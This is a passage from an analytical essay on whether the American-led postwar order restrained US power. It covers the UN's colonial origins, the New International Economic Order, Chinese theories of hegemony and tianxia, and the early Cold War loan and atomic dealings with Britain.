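Alena Drieschova objected that Porter gave the United States too much credit for making the rules. Drawing partly on Acharya's later work, she noted that Latin American states signed a declaration of human rights before the United Nations did, and that the right to self-determination owed much to the movement against colonial rule. Porter conceded the point. But states that helped write the rules could not necessarily enforce them on Washington. Latin American governments had campaigned for decades for a ban on intervention, and the United States ignored it in Guatemala.

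Drieschova also argued that a state which flagrantly breaks international law damages its reputation and therefore its power. Porter replied that no ally defected or cut off trade when the United States used napalm in Vietnam or assisted the mass killings in Indonesia. His reply weakens the claim that the core's institutions restrained American power in general. The allies would have had to punish such conduct themselves, and they had little reason to when it did not threaten them. They may even have been less willing to object because they valued their own place in the order.

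Members' voice was also limited. Another reviewer, Kjølv Egeland, pointed out that at the height of the Cold War about 4,000 American nuclear warheads were in West Germany alone. The deployments in Europe rested largely on classified agreements between governments, and the public had little say.

Ikenberry is right that the order later widened. NATO has grown from twelve members to 32, and the WTO has more than 160. But a country can join an institution without gaining much influence over its leader. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it had to let other members restrict surges of Chinese goods for twelve years under looser conditions than applied to other countries' exports. The United States also continued to pursue regime change after the Soviet threat had gone. Fortune (2026) lists Afghanistan, Iraq and, early in 2026, Venezuela as examples.

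### Who received restraint

An order limited to some countries could still support the self-binding account if its members differed from non-members in the way Ikenberry expects. He emphasises democracy, while critics suspect that a country's usefulness to the United States mattered more. The early cases help somewhat to decide between these explanations.

| Country | Government | What Washington wanted | What it gave or did |
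|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1949 | Democracy | A major ally in Europe | NATO membership |
| Portugal, 1949 | Dictatorship | Air bases in the Azores | NATO membership |
| Australia, 1951 | Democracy | Acceptance of a lenient peace with Japan | A loosely worded security pact |
| Spain, 1953 | Dictatorship | Air and naval bases | Aid, but no alliance |
| South Korea, 1953 | Authoritarian | Acceptance of the Korean armistice | A defence treaty, with control over its army |
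| Guatemala, 1954 | Elected | A friendlier government | A coup |

Democracy is a poor predictor of how the United States treated a country. Washington helped overthrow Árbenz, Guatemala's elected president, but accepted Portugal, a dictatorship, as a founding member of NATO. In O'Rourke's statistical analysis, covert regime change was most likely to succeed against weak states, democracies and American allies, so the openness that Ikenberry thinks makes a democracy's promises credible may also make it easier to subvert. Usefulness is a better predictor, if it means having something the United States badly wanted and could not simply take. Washington needed years of willing cooperation from Western Europe, but it could get what it wanted from Guatemala by replacing the president.

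Spain is the exception that supports Ikenberry's argument. Like Portugal, it had bases to offer, and American military planners wanted it in the alliance. But the European members had a say, and several refused to accept General Franco's dictatorship. Spain did not join until 1982, after his death and the return of democracy.

Membership may also have protected countries from American intervention. In Chile, which had no such alliance with Western Europe, the Nixon administration encouraged a coup to keep the elected socialist Salvador Allende from taking office in 1970, then financed his opponents until the army overthrew him in 1973. In 1974, army officers ended the dictatorship in Portugal, a NATO member, and communists entered the government. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, feared that the country was lost. The American ambassador and several Western European governments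 urged him to support Portugal's moderate parties instead of isolating the country, and he eventually agreed. O'Rourke includes Portugal among her covert cases, but the Socialists came first in a free election in 1975. Portugal's allies had argued for patience, but it was also easier for Washington to be patient because Portuguese voters preferred the parties it liked.

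## The case that the United Nations had imperial and racial foundations

Several scholars argue that some of the United Nations' founders meant it to protect empire, and that ideas about race shaped what it offered to colonised peoples. The UN might seem the part of the postwar order hardest to criticise as a Western club, because it admits nearly every state. Most of its members were already former colonies by the time the officers who took power in Lisbon in 1974 gave up Portugal's African colonies, the last large European empire overseas.

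### Smuts and the preamble

The historian Mark Mazower made this argument in *No Enchanted Palace* (2009). Its first chapter, *Jan Smuts and Imperial Internationalism*, suggests that the UN may have begun as a means of preserving colonial rule, at least in the minds of men like Smuts.

Jan Smuts, the South African prime minister, had led Boer commandos against Britain and later sat in its war cabinet. He thought quarrels among Europeans endangered what he saw as their civilising mission in Africa. His model for the world was the British Commonwealth, whose white-ruled dominions governed themselves but cooperated with London. After the First World War, he helped found the League of Nations and design its mandates, under which the victors governed Germany's former colonies and reported to the League. American Diplomacy's review of *No Enchanted Palace* (2010) quotes Mazower's description of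 the UN as a "warmed up" League.

In 1945 Smuts drafted a preamble for the UN Charter that spoke of human rights. The British Foreign Office merged it with its own text, and the founding conference in San Francisco amended the result. Smuts governed South Africa, which denied most of its people the vote because of their race. In 1943 the African National Congress (ANC) had asked for full citizenship, basing its case on the Atlantic Charter, the Anglo-American statement of war aims. Its president, Alfred Xuma, requested a meeting, and Smuts turned him down.

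Smuts probably saw little contradiction in defending both human rights and white rule. According to the historian Saul Dubow, in *Smuts, the United Nations and the Rhetoric of Race and Rights*, he took human rights to mean dignity and basic needs such as security, not political or racial equality. Smuts believed that people earned freedom as they developed.

Smuts is a striking example but limited evidence about the UN's design. He expected the "play" to be "fully written" before he reached San Francisco, and he was largely right, since American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials had drafted much of the Charter at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington the year before. The preamble imposes no specific duties. The Washington Times (2009) called Mazower's portrait of Smuts "at times almost a caricature", though its reviewer also credited Smuts with helping to persuade Churchill to accept the veto,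 which mattered much more than the preamble. The articles on colonies are better evidence for Mazower's argument.

### What the Charter offered colonies

Nearly a third of the world's people lived under colonial rule in 1945. The Charter divided their territories into three groups.

| Territory | Stated goal | Outside supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colonies | Self-government | Technical reports, for information only |
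| Trust territories | Self-government or independence | The General Assembly and a Trusteeship Council |
| Strategic trust territories | Self-government or independence | The Security Council |

Chapter XI of the United Nations Charter deals with ordinary colonies. It describes their welfare as a "sacred trust" and refers to peoples at "varying stages of advancement", but does not mention independence. It requires colonial powers to report on economic, social and educational conditions, but not on politics. China and the Soviet Union had wanted independence named as a goal, but the United States helped Britain and France confine the word to Chapter XII, on trust territories.

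A colonial power could place a colony under trusteeship, but none did. Ten of the eleven trust territories had been League mandates, and the other was a former Italian colony. More than seventy territories remained under the Charter's weaker chapter.

The third group was largely an American idea. The US armed forces wanted to keep the Pacific islands they had captured from Japan, and these became the only strategic trust territory. The United States administered them under the supervision of the Security Council, where it had a veto. It carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In 1954, after fallout from one test made people ill, Marshall Islanders petitioned the UN to stop the testing. The Trusteeship Council recommended precautions if Washington thought further tests necessary, and the tests continued for another four years. The United States had accepted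 international supervision of the islands, but on terms that let it keep control of them and test nuclear weapons there.

Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, the domestic jurisdiction clause, bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", unless the Security Council is enforcing peace. The Dumbarton Oaks draft had protected only matters "solely" within a state's jurisdiction, and the American delegation was among those that wanted the broader wording. The change gave both South Africa and the United States an argument against outside criticism of segregation.

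### Membership on unequal terms

Formal membership did not always protect a weak state either. In *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019), the political theorist Adom Getachew describes empire as "unequal integration", because an international system can include a people on terms that keep them subordinate. Her early examples are Ethiopia and Liberia, which belonged to the League of Nations but had heavier obligations and fewer rights than other members. Ethiopia had to promise to suppress slavery when it joined in 1923. Italy later used the survival of slavery there to help justify conquering the country, and the League's sanctions against Italy left out oil.

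Ethiopia's membership in the League of Nations did not restrain Italy and gave Italy another complaint, which is a problem for Ikenberry's theory. But the United States never joined the League, so the case is better evidence about institutions in general than about American conduct after 1945.

The political scientist Robert Vitalis helps to explain why scholars have paid so little attention to such cases. In *White World Order, Black Power Politics* (2015), he argues that in the early twentieth-century United States "international relations meant race relations". The new field's professors studied how white rule could last as contact between races grew. The *Journal of Race Development*, founded in 1910, became the *Journal of International Relations* and eventually *Foreign Affairs*, still the leading journal of the American foreign policy establishment. Vitalis found no white scholar in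 the field in the 1920s or 1930s who argued for colonial self-government. Black scholars at Howard University in Washington challenged racial hierarchy, but the profession largely ignored them.

After 1945 the field turned to relations between states and mostly stopped discussing race. The historian Susan Pedersen, in *Destined to Disappear*, finds Vitalis convincing on the early period but thinks his account of this later change is convoluted. Vitalis studies professors and does not show that their ideas determined the Charter, although one of the Howard scholars, Ralph Bunche, was in the American delegation at San Francisco and helped draft the colonial chapters. Still, a theory about how a strong state treats weaker states leaves out people who have no state, and they were a large part of humanity in 1945.

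### India's complaint against South Africa

The colonial powers soon lost control of what the General Assembly discussed. India was a founding member of the UN although it did not become independent until 1947. In 1946 it complained that South Africa was discriminating against people of Indian descent, especially through a new law restricting where they could buy land. The head of its delegation, Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, used Smuts's own words about human rights against him.

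Smuts replied that the law was a domestic matter under Article 2(7). India answered that South Africa had broken the Charter and earlier agreements between the two governments. The Assembly sided with India by 32 votes to 15, barely the two-thirds majority it needed, with the United States and Britain voting against. It also refused to let South Africa annex South West Africa (now Namibia), a former German colony that South Africa had governed under a League mandate. Xuma had travelled to New York to lobby against the annexation, and he finally met Smuts there. "He talks about us but won't talk to us," Xuma said of his prime minister. Smuts, who had written the preamble, complained privately that he now stood "exposed as a hypocrite and a double-faced time server".

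In its first fifteen years, the General Assembly passed 24 resolutions condemning or deploring the South African government, which went on building apartheid, its system of racial separation. The United States often held back from condemning South Africa. An *Editorial Note* by the Office of the Historian at the State Department records that in the 1956–57 session the American delegation was instructed to abstain on any resolution about South African Indians stronger than the previous year's. In 1974 the United States, Britain and France vetoed South Africa's expulsion from the UN. Three years later the Security Council imposed a compulsory arms embargo on South Africa, its first against a member state.

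Dubow suggests that South Africa may have done more to shape the UN than the UN did to change South Africa. The complaint did establish that Article 2(7) would not prevent debate about racial discrimination, which Smuts had not expected. But the permanent members of the Security Council still had to agree to any compulsory action, and they took three decades to do so.

### The 1960 declaration on colonial independence

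The General Assembly gives each member one vote, so decolonisation changed its majority. Seventeen countries, nearly all of them African, joined the UN in 1960, bringing its membership to 99, up from 51 in 1945. In November of that year, 43 African and Asian states proposed a declaration calling for a speedy and unconditional end to colonialism. The Charter had referred to stages of advancement, but the declaration stated that a lack of preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

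President Eisenhower was ready to vote for the declaration until the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to him on 9 December. In *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, Macmillan said that he was "very shocked", reminded Eisenhower that his secretary of state, Christian Herter, had called the text "nauseating", and asked that the two countries at least abstain together. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the vote, Eisenhower raised the idea of abstaining with Herter that morning and ordered it that evening. Herter had pointed out that the resolution would pass anyway, but Eisenhower was troubled that "our strongest ally feels this way". He replied to Macmillan that the United States supported the declaration's general principles but could not accept some of its wording.

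The General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples on 14 December 1960 by 89 votes to none. Hansard (1960), the record of the British Parliament, lists the nine countries that abstained: Australia, Belgium, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, Spain, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Zelma George, a Black member of the American delegation, stood and applauded the result.

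The episode partly supports Ikenberry, because an ally changed American policy simply by objecting to it. But Macmillan did so in a private letter between friends, without help from any institution, and he spoke for an empire against the wishes of 43 other governments. Loyalty to the alliance did not require abstention either, since the United Nations' record of the vote on the *Declaration on the granting of independence to colonial countries and peoples* (1960) shows nine NATO members in favour, including the Netherlands, which still had colonies.

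The declaration was only a recommendation, but it gained legal weight. In 2019 the International Court of Justice relied on it in an advisory opinion that Britain had unlawfully separated the Chagos Islands from Mauritius before Mauritian independence. One of the islands, Diego Garcia, has a large American base. In 2025 Britain signed a treaty to hand the islands over to Mauritius, with a 99-year lease that would let the base stay.

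These events are evidence that an institution's origin does not settle what it later does, and Mazower does not claim otherwise. NewSouth Books' summary of *No Enchanted Palace* credits India's first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, with helping to turn the UN from an instrument of empire into "a forum for ending it". The change was possible because new members could outvote the founders in the Assembly. They could not do the same in the Security Council, where the founders' intentions lasted longest because no permanent member can lose its seat without its own consent.

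### The New International Economic Order

After political independence, the new states depended on selling raw materials as much as before. If the price of sugar falls by 20 per cent while the price of tractors rises by 20 per cent, a sugar exporter must sell 50 per cent more sugar to buy the same tractor. In Getachew's account, leaders such as Julius Nyerere of Tanzania and Michael Manley of Jamaica concluded that self-determination also required changes to the world economy. They compared poor countries to a working class that had produced much of the rich countries' wealth and was entitled to a larger share of it.

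In May 1974 the Assembly adopted their programme, the New International Economic Order, without a vote. Its aims were stable and fairer commodity prices, better access to rich countries' markets, control over foreign companies and natural resources, and more say in the IMF and World Bank. In December the Assembly adopted a related charter of states' economic rights by 120 votes to 6. The United States voted against it, as did Britain, West Germany and three smaller European states.

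Rich countries mostly defeated the programme by negotiating elsewhere. The Assembly could not order anyone to pay more for copper or to change the voting shares in the IMF, where the United States alone held about a fifth of the votes. Henry Kissinger offered limited help with export earnings and tried to separate the oil exporters from poorer countries that were struggling to pay for their oil. Long talks in Paris ended in 1977 with little agreement. Developing countries had wanted a $6 billion fund to steady commodity prices, but in 1980 settled for $750 million. Then American interest rates rose sharply, and from 1982 many of these countries could no longer pay their debts. They turned to the IMF, which lent on condition that they cut spending and, often, opened their markets.

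Getachew calls this period a "neoliberal counterrevolution". Divisions among the developing countries also contributed to the defeat, since the oil exporters' success had made many of the others poorer. The United States could win without breaking any rule because it had the most votes in the institutions with money, while the institution that gave every country an equal vote had very little.

### Southern authors of the postwar rules

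Other scholars question how far the great powers wrote these rules alone. In *Forgotten Foundations of Bretton Woods* (2014), the political economist Eric Helleiner shows that American plans for the IMF and World Bank grew partly out of work with Latin American governments in the late 1930s and early 1940s. More than half of the 44 governments at the 1944 conference came from poorer regions. The British economist John Maynard Keynes thought many of these governments had nothing to contribute, but Mexico's delegates won a clause giving development projects equitable consideration alongside postwar reconstruction.

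Kathryn Sikkink, a political scientist, makes a similar case about human rights in *Latin American Countries as Norm Protagonists of the Idea of International Human Rights* (2014). Latin American states were the largest regional group at San Francisco, with 20 of the 50 delegations, and several pressed for stronger language on rights. The Dumbarton Oaks draft mentioned human rights once, while the finished Charter mentions them seven times after the preamble, including in articles that commit members to promote them. On this evidence, Latin American diplomats did more than Smuts to give human rights a practical place in the UN.

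Both accounts weaken the claim that the order was purely an imperial design. They offer less evidence that its Southern authors could hold the United States to it. By Helleiner's own account, Washington lost interest in much of the development agenda soon after the war, when it turned its attention to Europe.

### Injustice and constraint

An unjust order can still constrain its leaders, although critics sometimes treat the injustice of the postwar order as proof that it did not. Suppose that three empires promise never to seize one another's colonies, and keep the promise despite real sacrifices. Each has bound itself, but the people in the colonies have gained almost nothing. Similarly, the Charter's colonial chapters could be unjust while the United States kept its promises to Western Europe.

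Injustice weakens the claim that the order rested on consent. The Nation's *Soft Sells*, a review of Ikenberry's *Liberal Leviathan*, argues that hegemony and empire lie on a continuum, and that an international order must become less hegemonic as it becomes more liberal. The dispute over the New International Economic Order fits this argument well, because a majority of states asked for a more equal system and the United States helped defeat their effort.

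The UN's power to make demands of Washington on race and empire is a useful test of whether it constrained the United States. In 1947 the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) petitioned the UN over the treatment of Black Americans. The American delegation refused to sponsor the petition, and the UN's human rights bodies declined to investigate. The publicity embarrassed the government, which later told the Supreme Court that segregation was damaging the country abroad, but no UN body had required it to act.

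Puerto Rico is a closer test, because the United States had to report on it every year under Chapter XI. In 1953 Washington asked the Assembly to end that duty. An American delegate said that the island now governed itself under a compact that neither side could end alone, and Eisenhower promised to recommend independence if its legislature asked for it. The Assembly agreed by 26 votes to 16, with 18 abstentions. The strongest state had made a public commitment because of the reporting duty, but once the reports stopped, the UN had no regular way to check it. In 2016 the Supreme Court ruled that Puerto Rico's power to govern itself came ultimately from Congress, and Congress put the island's finances under a board that Puerto Ricans had not elected.

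## Chinese scholars on hegemony under liberal rhetoric

Many Chinese scholars of international relations think the United States usually acts as a hegemon that promises rules and freedom to everyone and then decides for itself when the rules apply. It told the UN General Assembly, for example, that Puerto Rico governed itself, while Congress kept the power to overrule the island.

Several of these scholars hold posts close to the government. In *Reconceptualizing International Order*, Xiong, Peterson and Braumoeller (2024) reviewed books by four of the most influential. They note that scholars pass ideas to policymakers through internal reports and conferences, and that policymakers use the same channels to tell scholars what they want. But they found no shared plan for a Chinese-led order among the four, who disagree about whether order needs a dominant state and how much sovereignty countries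 should keep.

### Yan Xuetong and the leader's own conduct

Yan Xuetong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls his theory moral realism. He starts from much the same assumptions as Western realists and wants to explain how a rising state can displace a dominant one that is still ahead in wealth, technology and arms. His answer is political leadership. He argues that a state's strength determines its interests, but its type of leadership determines how it pursues them.

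His theory ranks humane authority (*wangdao*) above hegemony (*baquan*) among four kinds of international leadership. Larson (2020) writes in *Can China Change the International System?* that a humane authority follows the same norms towards rivals and friends, while a hegemon applies a double standard. American policy on nuclear weapons illustrates the double standard well. Washington imposed sanctions on Iran, which had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, over its nuclear programme, but in 2008 it opened civilian nuclear trade with India, which had never signed the treaty and had tested bombs. Critics more often cite the invasion of Iraq.

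Hegemony in this sense is better than bullying. Yan draws on Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BC, who thought a hegemon had to be reliable. The ancient historian Sima Qian tells a story about one of Xunzi's hegemons, Duke Huan of Qi, who promised at knifepoint to return land he had taken from a neighbouring state. Once he was safe he wanted to break his word, but his minister persuaded him to keep it, and other rulers began to trust him. In the most defensible version of Ikenberry's account, the United States is close to a hegemon of this kind, which keeps its word to its partners and does as it likes elsewhere. Ikenberry and Yan disagree more about whether such behaviour is good enough than about how such a state behaves.

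Ikenberry and Yan also differ on why other states believe the leader. Ikenberry credits institutions that make its promises hard to break, while Yan credits its record of obeying its own rules. Xiong and colleagues explain that the dominant state in Yan's theory must behave morally before it can promote moral principles to others, and only then does it gain the authority to reward and punish. The New York Journal of Books review of his 2019 book, *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers*, quotes him as saying that moral actions give a rising power credibility, which leads to "authority and greater international power".

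Yan and Mearsheimer both think powerful states make the rules, but Mearsheimer leaves morality out of his explanation, while Yan thinks it adds to a state's power. If two great powers are competing for followers, the one that behaves better should attract more of them. The leading state therefore has a selfish reason to restrain itself, even without a treaty or a court.

The evidence for Yan's view is mixed. In Porter's examples of Vietnam and Indonesia, American conduct drove no ally away, which suggests that a double standard may harm a hegemon less than Yan supposes. Yan could reply that the damage accumulates slowly and mostly among countries outside the alliances, but he would then need a way to measure it.

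Yan holds China to the same standard. An interviewer at the University of Pennsylvania noted that he sharply criticizes both Chinese and American exceptionalism and insists that China must reform at home before it can advance abroad. In *Urging China to Adopt a More Assertive Foreign Policy*, Yan (2016) called for more military partnerships abroad and a more humane society at home.

### Zhao Tingyang and an order without outsiders

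Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, objects to any order that has outsiders. His alternative is *tianxia*, an ancient Chinese term meaning "all under heaven". *Rethinking Empire from a Chinese Concept ‘All-under-Heaven’ (Tian-xia, 天下)* (Zhao 2006) gives the term three meanings: the earth, the hearts of its peoples, and an institution that governs the whole world as one family. In his view, Western political theory does not go beyond the nation-state, so even the United Nations is mostly a market where states bargain. By this standard, an order with limited membership, such as NATO, would be defective however well it treated its members.

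Zhao also notes that Western countries developed democracy, equality and liberty at home but never extended them to relations among states. This contradicts Ikenberry's comparison of the postwar settlement to a constitution. Zhao describes the United States as a new kind of empire that both plays the game and defines its rules, and he thinks the UN has no power to stop it. Schweller's dilemma about institutions and strong states leads to much the same conclusion. But Schweller treats the weakness of institutions as unavoidable, while Zhao wants a stronger world institution.

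His model is the Zhou dynasty, which overthrew the Shang around 1046 BC and then had to govern a vast territory with many vassals, a problem very like the one facing Ikenberry's postwar winner. In Xiong and colleagues' summary, the Zhou offered greater benefits than independence did and excluded nobody, so outsiders wanted to join. But as Gruber argued, a powerful state can also make outsiders want to join by making independence worse.

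Chinese history supports Zhao's idea less than he needs it to. The historian Ge Zhaoguang, of Fudan University, has argued that the old *tianxia* had a clear inside and outside, with civilised Chinese ranked above barbarians. Zhao says that after 221 BC foreign countries chose whether to pay tribute to the Chinese emperor. But the Ming dynasty annexed Vietnam in 1407 and held it for twenty years until a rebellion drove it out. In *Harmony and War* (2011), the political scientist Yuan-kang Wang found that Song and Ming rulers generally expanded when strong and turned to defence when weak, as realists would expect.

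Zhao concedes that no dynasty ever achieved *tianxia*, which protects the ideal from criticism based on the historical record. But he also credits *tianxia* with long periods of peace in China, which it cannot have produced if it never existed. A review of *All under Heaven*, one of his later books, quotes a description of the system as a "Sino-centric hierarchical relationship among unequals", though the reviewer adds that Zhao would deny wanting Chinese dominance. In *Why “All Under Heaven” is Wrong*, Hopwood-Phillips (2025) more harshly calls his latest work "as empty as ever".

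### Qin Yaqing, Ren Xiao and the limits of rules

In *A Relational Theory of World Politics* (2016), Qin Yaqing, a former president of China Foreign Affairs University, begins with relationships and treats states as "actors-in-relations". What a government wants depends partly on whom it is dealing with. A government alarmed by a rival's new missile across the border may welcome the same missile if an ally owns it. Qin thinks Western theories are wrong to begin with separate, self-interested states and then try to explain how those states might cooperate.

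Qin accepts that rules have worked, but thinks states will doubt them once nobody can enforce them or they stop bringing benefits. He wants to supplement rules with trust, which grows when governments treat one another well over many years. His examples include the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, whose members keep talking even when they agree on little. According to Xiong and colleagues, he does not explain how rules and relationships would fit together.

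His theory does address a gap in the Western debate. If no court can compel the strongest state, a relationship it values might still restrain it. But a stronger state can also use a relationship to put pressure on a weaker one, which often needs written rules most when the relationship has gone wrong. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile defence system, Chinese tour groups stopped coming, and China closed most of the local stores of Lotte, the company that had provided the site. Beijing never announced sanctions, which left Seoul with little to challenge under trade law.

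Ren Xiao, also at Fudan, objects to Ikenberry's claim that democracies are especially able to cooperate. He argues that an order built on similarity leads strong states to pressure those that differ, for example by trying to make them democratic. He prefers "heterogeneous symbiosis", in which different kinds of state cooperate as equals. Xiong and colleagues point out that respecting the diversity of states does not protect diversity within them. They also see a conflict between Ren and Zhao, because Ren's principle favours strong sovereignty, which Zhao's *tianxia* would erode.

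### Which order China supports

Fu Ying has made the best-known attempt to say which parts of the existing order China accepts. She is a former ambassador to London and chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature in 2016, so she spoke more as an official than as a scholar. In *Putting the Order(s) Shift in Perspective*, a speech in Munich, Fu (2016) said that the American-led "world order" rested on Western values, American alliances, and international institutions including the UN. When Chinese leaders say they support the "international order", she said, they mean only the UN-based institutions and norms. She said China could not fully support the rest because Western governments rejected its political system and the alliances put their members' security above everyone else's.

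*China and the Future of International Order*, which Fu (2016) presented in London that July, called China a founder and beneficiary of the UN-led system. Her distinction helps explain why China supports the Security Council but opposes NATO, which can seem contradictory. But China also gained from the part of the order it does not support. Its exporters relied on the American market and shipped their goods through seas that the American navy patrolled.

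Wang Jisi, of Peking University, gives the American-led part of the international order more credit. In *The Plot Against China?* (2021), he describes an old, unspoken bargain in which the United States would not openly try to destabilise Communist Party rule in China, and China would not deliberately weaken the American-led order. Trade and personal contacts between the two countries grew enormously under this arrangement. Wang treats American leadership as something China could accept and benefit from, as long as Washington left China's domestic politics alone.

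### The government's case

The official criticism is blunter than the scholars'. In *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), also issued by the state news agency Xinhua, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accuses Washington of using or discarding international rules "as it sees fit". The ministry lists American withdrawals from UNESCO, the Paris climate agreement, the UN Human Rights Council and two arms control treaties.

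The departures are real, but most broke no rule, because the agreements allowed members to leave. They are better evidence that the United States could escape its commitments with little penalty. Other parts of the paper are unreliable. For example, it claims that the United States ousted Ferdinand Marcos, the ruler of the Philippines, in 1986. Mass protests and an army mutiny brought him down, and the Reagan administration, which had long supported him, abandoned him only at the end.

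China set out its own proposal in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025), which calls for sovereign equality, a larger voice for developing countries, and international law without double standards. It asks major countries to lead in defending that law but provides no way to make them obey it. *Beijing's Latest Global Leadership Bid*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that the language of reform conceals a deeper strategic aim.

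China's State Council Information Office rejected hegemonic stability theory by name in its June 2026 white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, saying that such ideas had produced disunity and injustice. Yan, by contrast, thinks only a dominant state can establish a moral order. The 2023 paper also recommends "dialogue and partnership, not confrontation or alliance", while Yan has long urged China to form alliances.

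### What would restrain China

The 2026 white paper cites the commitment to peaceful development in China's constitution. The legislature added that commitment in March 2018, in the same amendments that removed the two-term limit on the presidency. No Chinese court can strike down a foreign policy for violating the constitution. The promise therefore depends on China's leaders, who have recently shown how easily they can change the constitution.

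The UN-centred order that China supports also places few limits on the country. China has a veto in the Security Council, as the United States does. In 1972 Beijing disowned an earlier Chinese government's acceptance of the World Court's compulsory jurisdiction, and it has never accepted that jurisdiction itself. In 2025 it helped found the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, but mediators cannot impose an agreement on the parties.

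In her London speech, Fu had defended Chinese construction on disputed reefs in the South China Sea. Six days later, on 12 July 2016, a tribunal ruled on a case the Philippines had brought under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China ratified in 1996. It found that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea and had violated Philippine rights. China, which had refused to take part, declared the ruling void. It argued that the case was really about sovereignty and sea boundaries, which were outside the tribunal's powers, but the tribunal had considered this objection and rejected most of it. The United States responded in much the same way when it lost a case to Nicaragua in 1986.

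Some of China's neighbours already doubted its commitment to equality. At a regional meeting in Hanoi in 2010, several Southeast Asian governments raised the South China Sea dispute. Yang Jiechi, then China's foreign minister, reportedly replied that China was a big country and others were small countries, "and that's just a fact".

The scholars offer other kinds of restraint, but all are fragile. In Yan's theory, a leading state that behaves badly loses followers. But he thinks rivalry makes great powers especially willing to behave well, so a China that had overtaken every rival would have less reason to do so. A new Chinese leader could also abandon humane authority, the same worry that Western Europeans had about future American presidents. Xiong and colleagues ask who would decide what counts as moral conduct, and how to stop powerful states from bending the standard.

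Zhao thinks a ruler of *tianxia* loses the right to govern once the people withdraw their support. But he distrusts elections and would judge support by carefully observing social trends, because he thinks an elite knows better than most people what is good for them. If that elite governs, it will be judging its own legitimacy.

In *China and the logic of illiberal hegemony*, Lim and Ikenberry note that China sometimes works within existing institutions to gain a larger voice and sometimes founds new ones that give it more authority. Ikenberry's theory implies that China's promises would be less credible than America's, since outsiders can see little of how Beijing makes decisions. But Ikenberry himself now doubts whether polarised democracies can make lasting commitments, which narrows the gap in credibility.

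Zhao's world institution is the only one of these proposals that might compel a powerful China to obey. It would also require countries to give up much of their sovereignty, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls sovereign equality "the foremost premise of global governance".

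## Did the Soviet threat, not institutional design, produce American restraint?

Yan Xuetong thinks rivalry makes great powers behave better, and many Western realists similarly argue that the United States treated its allies well because it needed them against the Soviet Union. The timing of American restraint provides a rough test of this argument. If fear of Moscow produced the restraint, Washington should have driven hard bargains with its friends until about 1947, when it adopted containment, the policy of blocking any further spread of Soviet power. It should then have become more generous, and hardened again after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. If Ikenberry is right that restraint came from a wide power gap and shared democracy, it should appear in all three periods, because both conditions were present throughout.

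### Rules written before the rivalry

Deudney and Ikenberry (1999) emphasise in *The nature and sources of liberal international order* that the Western order began before the Cold War had fully begun. Soviet delegates took part in the 1944 Bretton Woods conference and obtained the third-largest quota in the IMF, although the Soviet Union never joined. The UN Charter gave the Soviet Union a veto.

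The political scientist Kyle Lascurettes argues in *Orders of Exclusion* (2020) that leading states rewrite the rules when they fear a new rival, mainly to weaken it and keep it out. In a review of the book in *Roundtable XII-12* (Shifrinson, Ashford and colleagues 2021), Ikenberry wrote that Roosevelt's planners were trying above all to prevent another Great Depression and another collapse of democracy, not to exclude the Soviets. Lascurettes replied that Roosevelt did imagine an inclusive order, but that his successors built an exclusive Western one aimed at Moscow. He also accepted that learning from past failures sometimes explains at least as much as his own theory.

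Bretton Woods and the UN can therefore be explained without the Soviet threat. But they required little sacrifice from the United States in their first years, so the way Washington treated Britain, its closest ally, is better evidence about restraint.

### The loan to Britain

The United States had supplied its allies with food, fuel and weapons under Lend-Lease without demanding cash. Truman ended the programme in August 1945, a week after Japan's surrender. Congress had forbidden its use for postwar reconstruction, but the British had expected a more gradual end. They had sold foreign investments and given up much of their export trade to fight the war, and could no longer pay for their imports.

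Keynes went to Washington hoping for a gift or an interest-free loan, but in December he got a loan of $3.75 billion at 2 per cent interest, repayable in fifty annual instalments. In return, Britain had to make sterling convertible within a year of the loan taking effect, so that foreigners who earned pounds through trade could exchange them for dollars. The IMF treaty would have let Britain put this off for several years. Washington thus used a bilateral deal to take away a protection that its own multilateral institution had just granted.

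Sterling became convertible on 15 July 1947. Foreigners rushed to change pounds into dollars, and Britain suspended convertibility five weeks later, with most of the loan gone. The United States accepted the suspension. For years afterwards it let Western European governments restrict imports from the dollar area, and sterling did not become convertible again until 1958.

This new patience fits the threat explanation, since by then Washington needed a strong Britain. But the crisis had also shown that the old policy did not work, and both reasons for patience emerged in the same summer. Fear of Moscow had already helped the original loan through Congress. When the House of Representatives approved it in July 1946, by 219 votes to 155, its supporters presented it as a way to keep communism out of Western Europe.

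### A broken promise to share the bomb

Britain had been among the first countries to explore atomic weapons, but in 1943 it pooled its work with the much larger American project. Roosevelt and Churchill set the terms that August in a secret agreement at Quebec. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) begins with a promise by the two countries never to use the bomb against each other, followed by a promise not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. Their scientists would exchange research freely, but the sharing of information about building large plants would be arranged case by case.

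In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill went further and agreed that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt died the following April, and the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the agreement, so Churchill enclosed a photograph of the British copy in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

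Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill as prime minister in July 1945, flew to Washington that November. Time reported that before the trip, Churchill and the new foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, urged the House of Commons to accept a temporary American monopoly on making the bomb. Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, then signed a short memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy.

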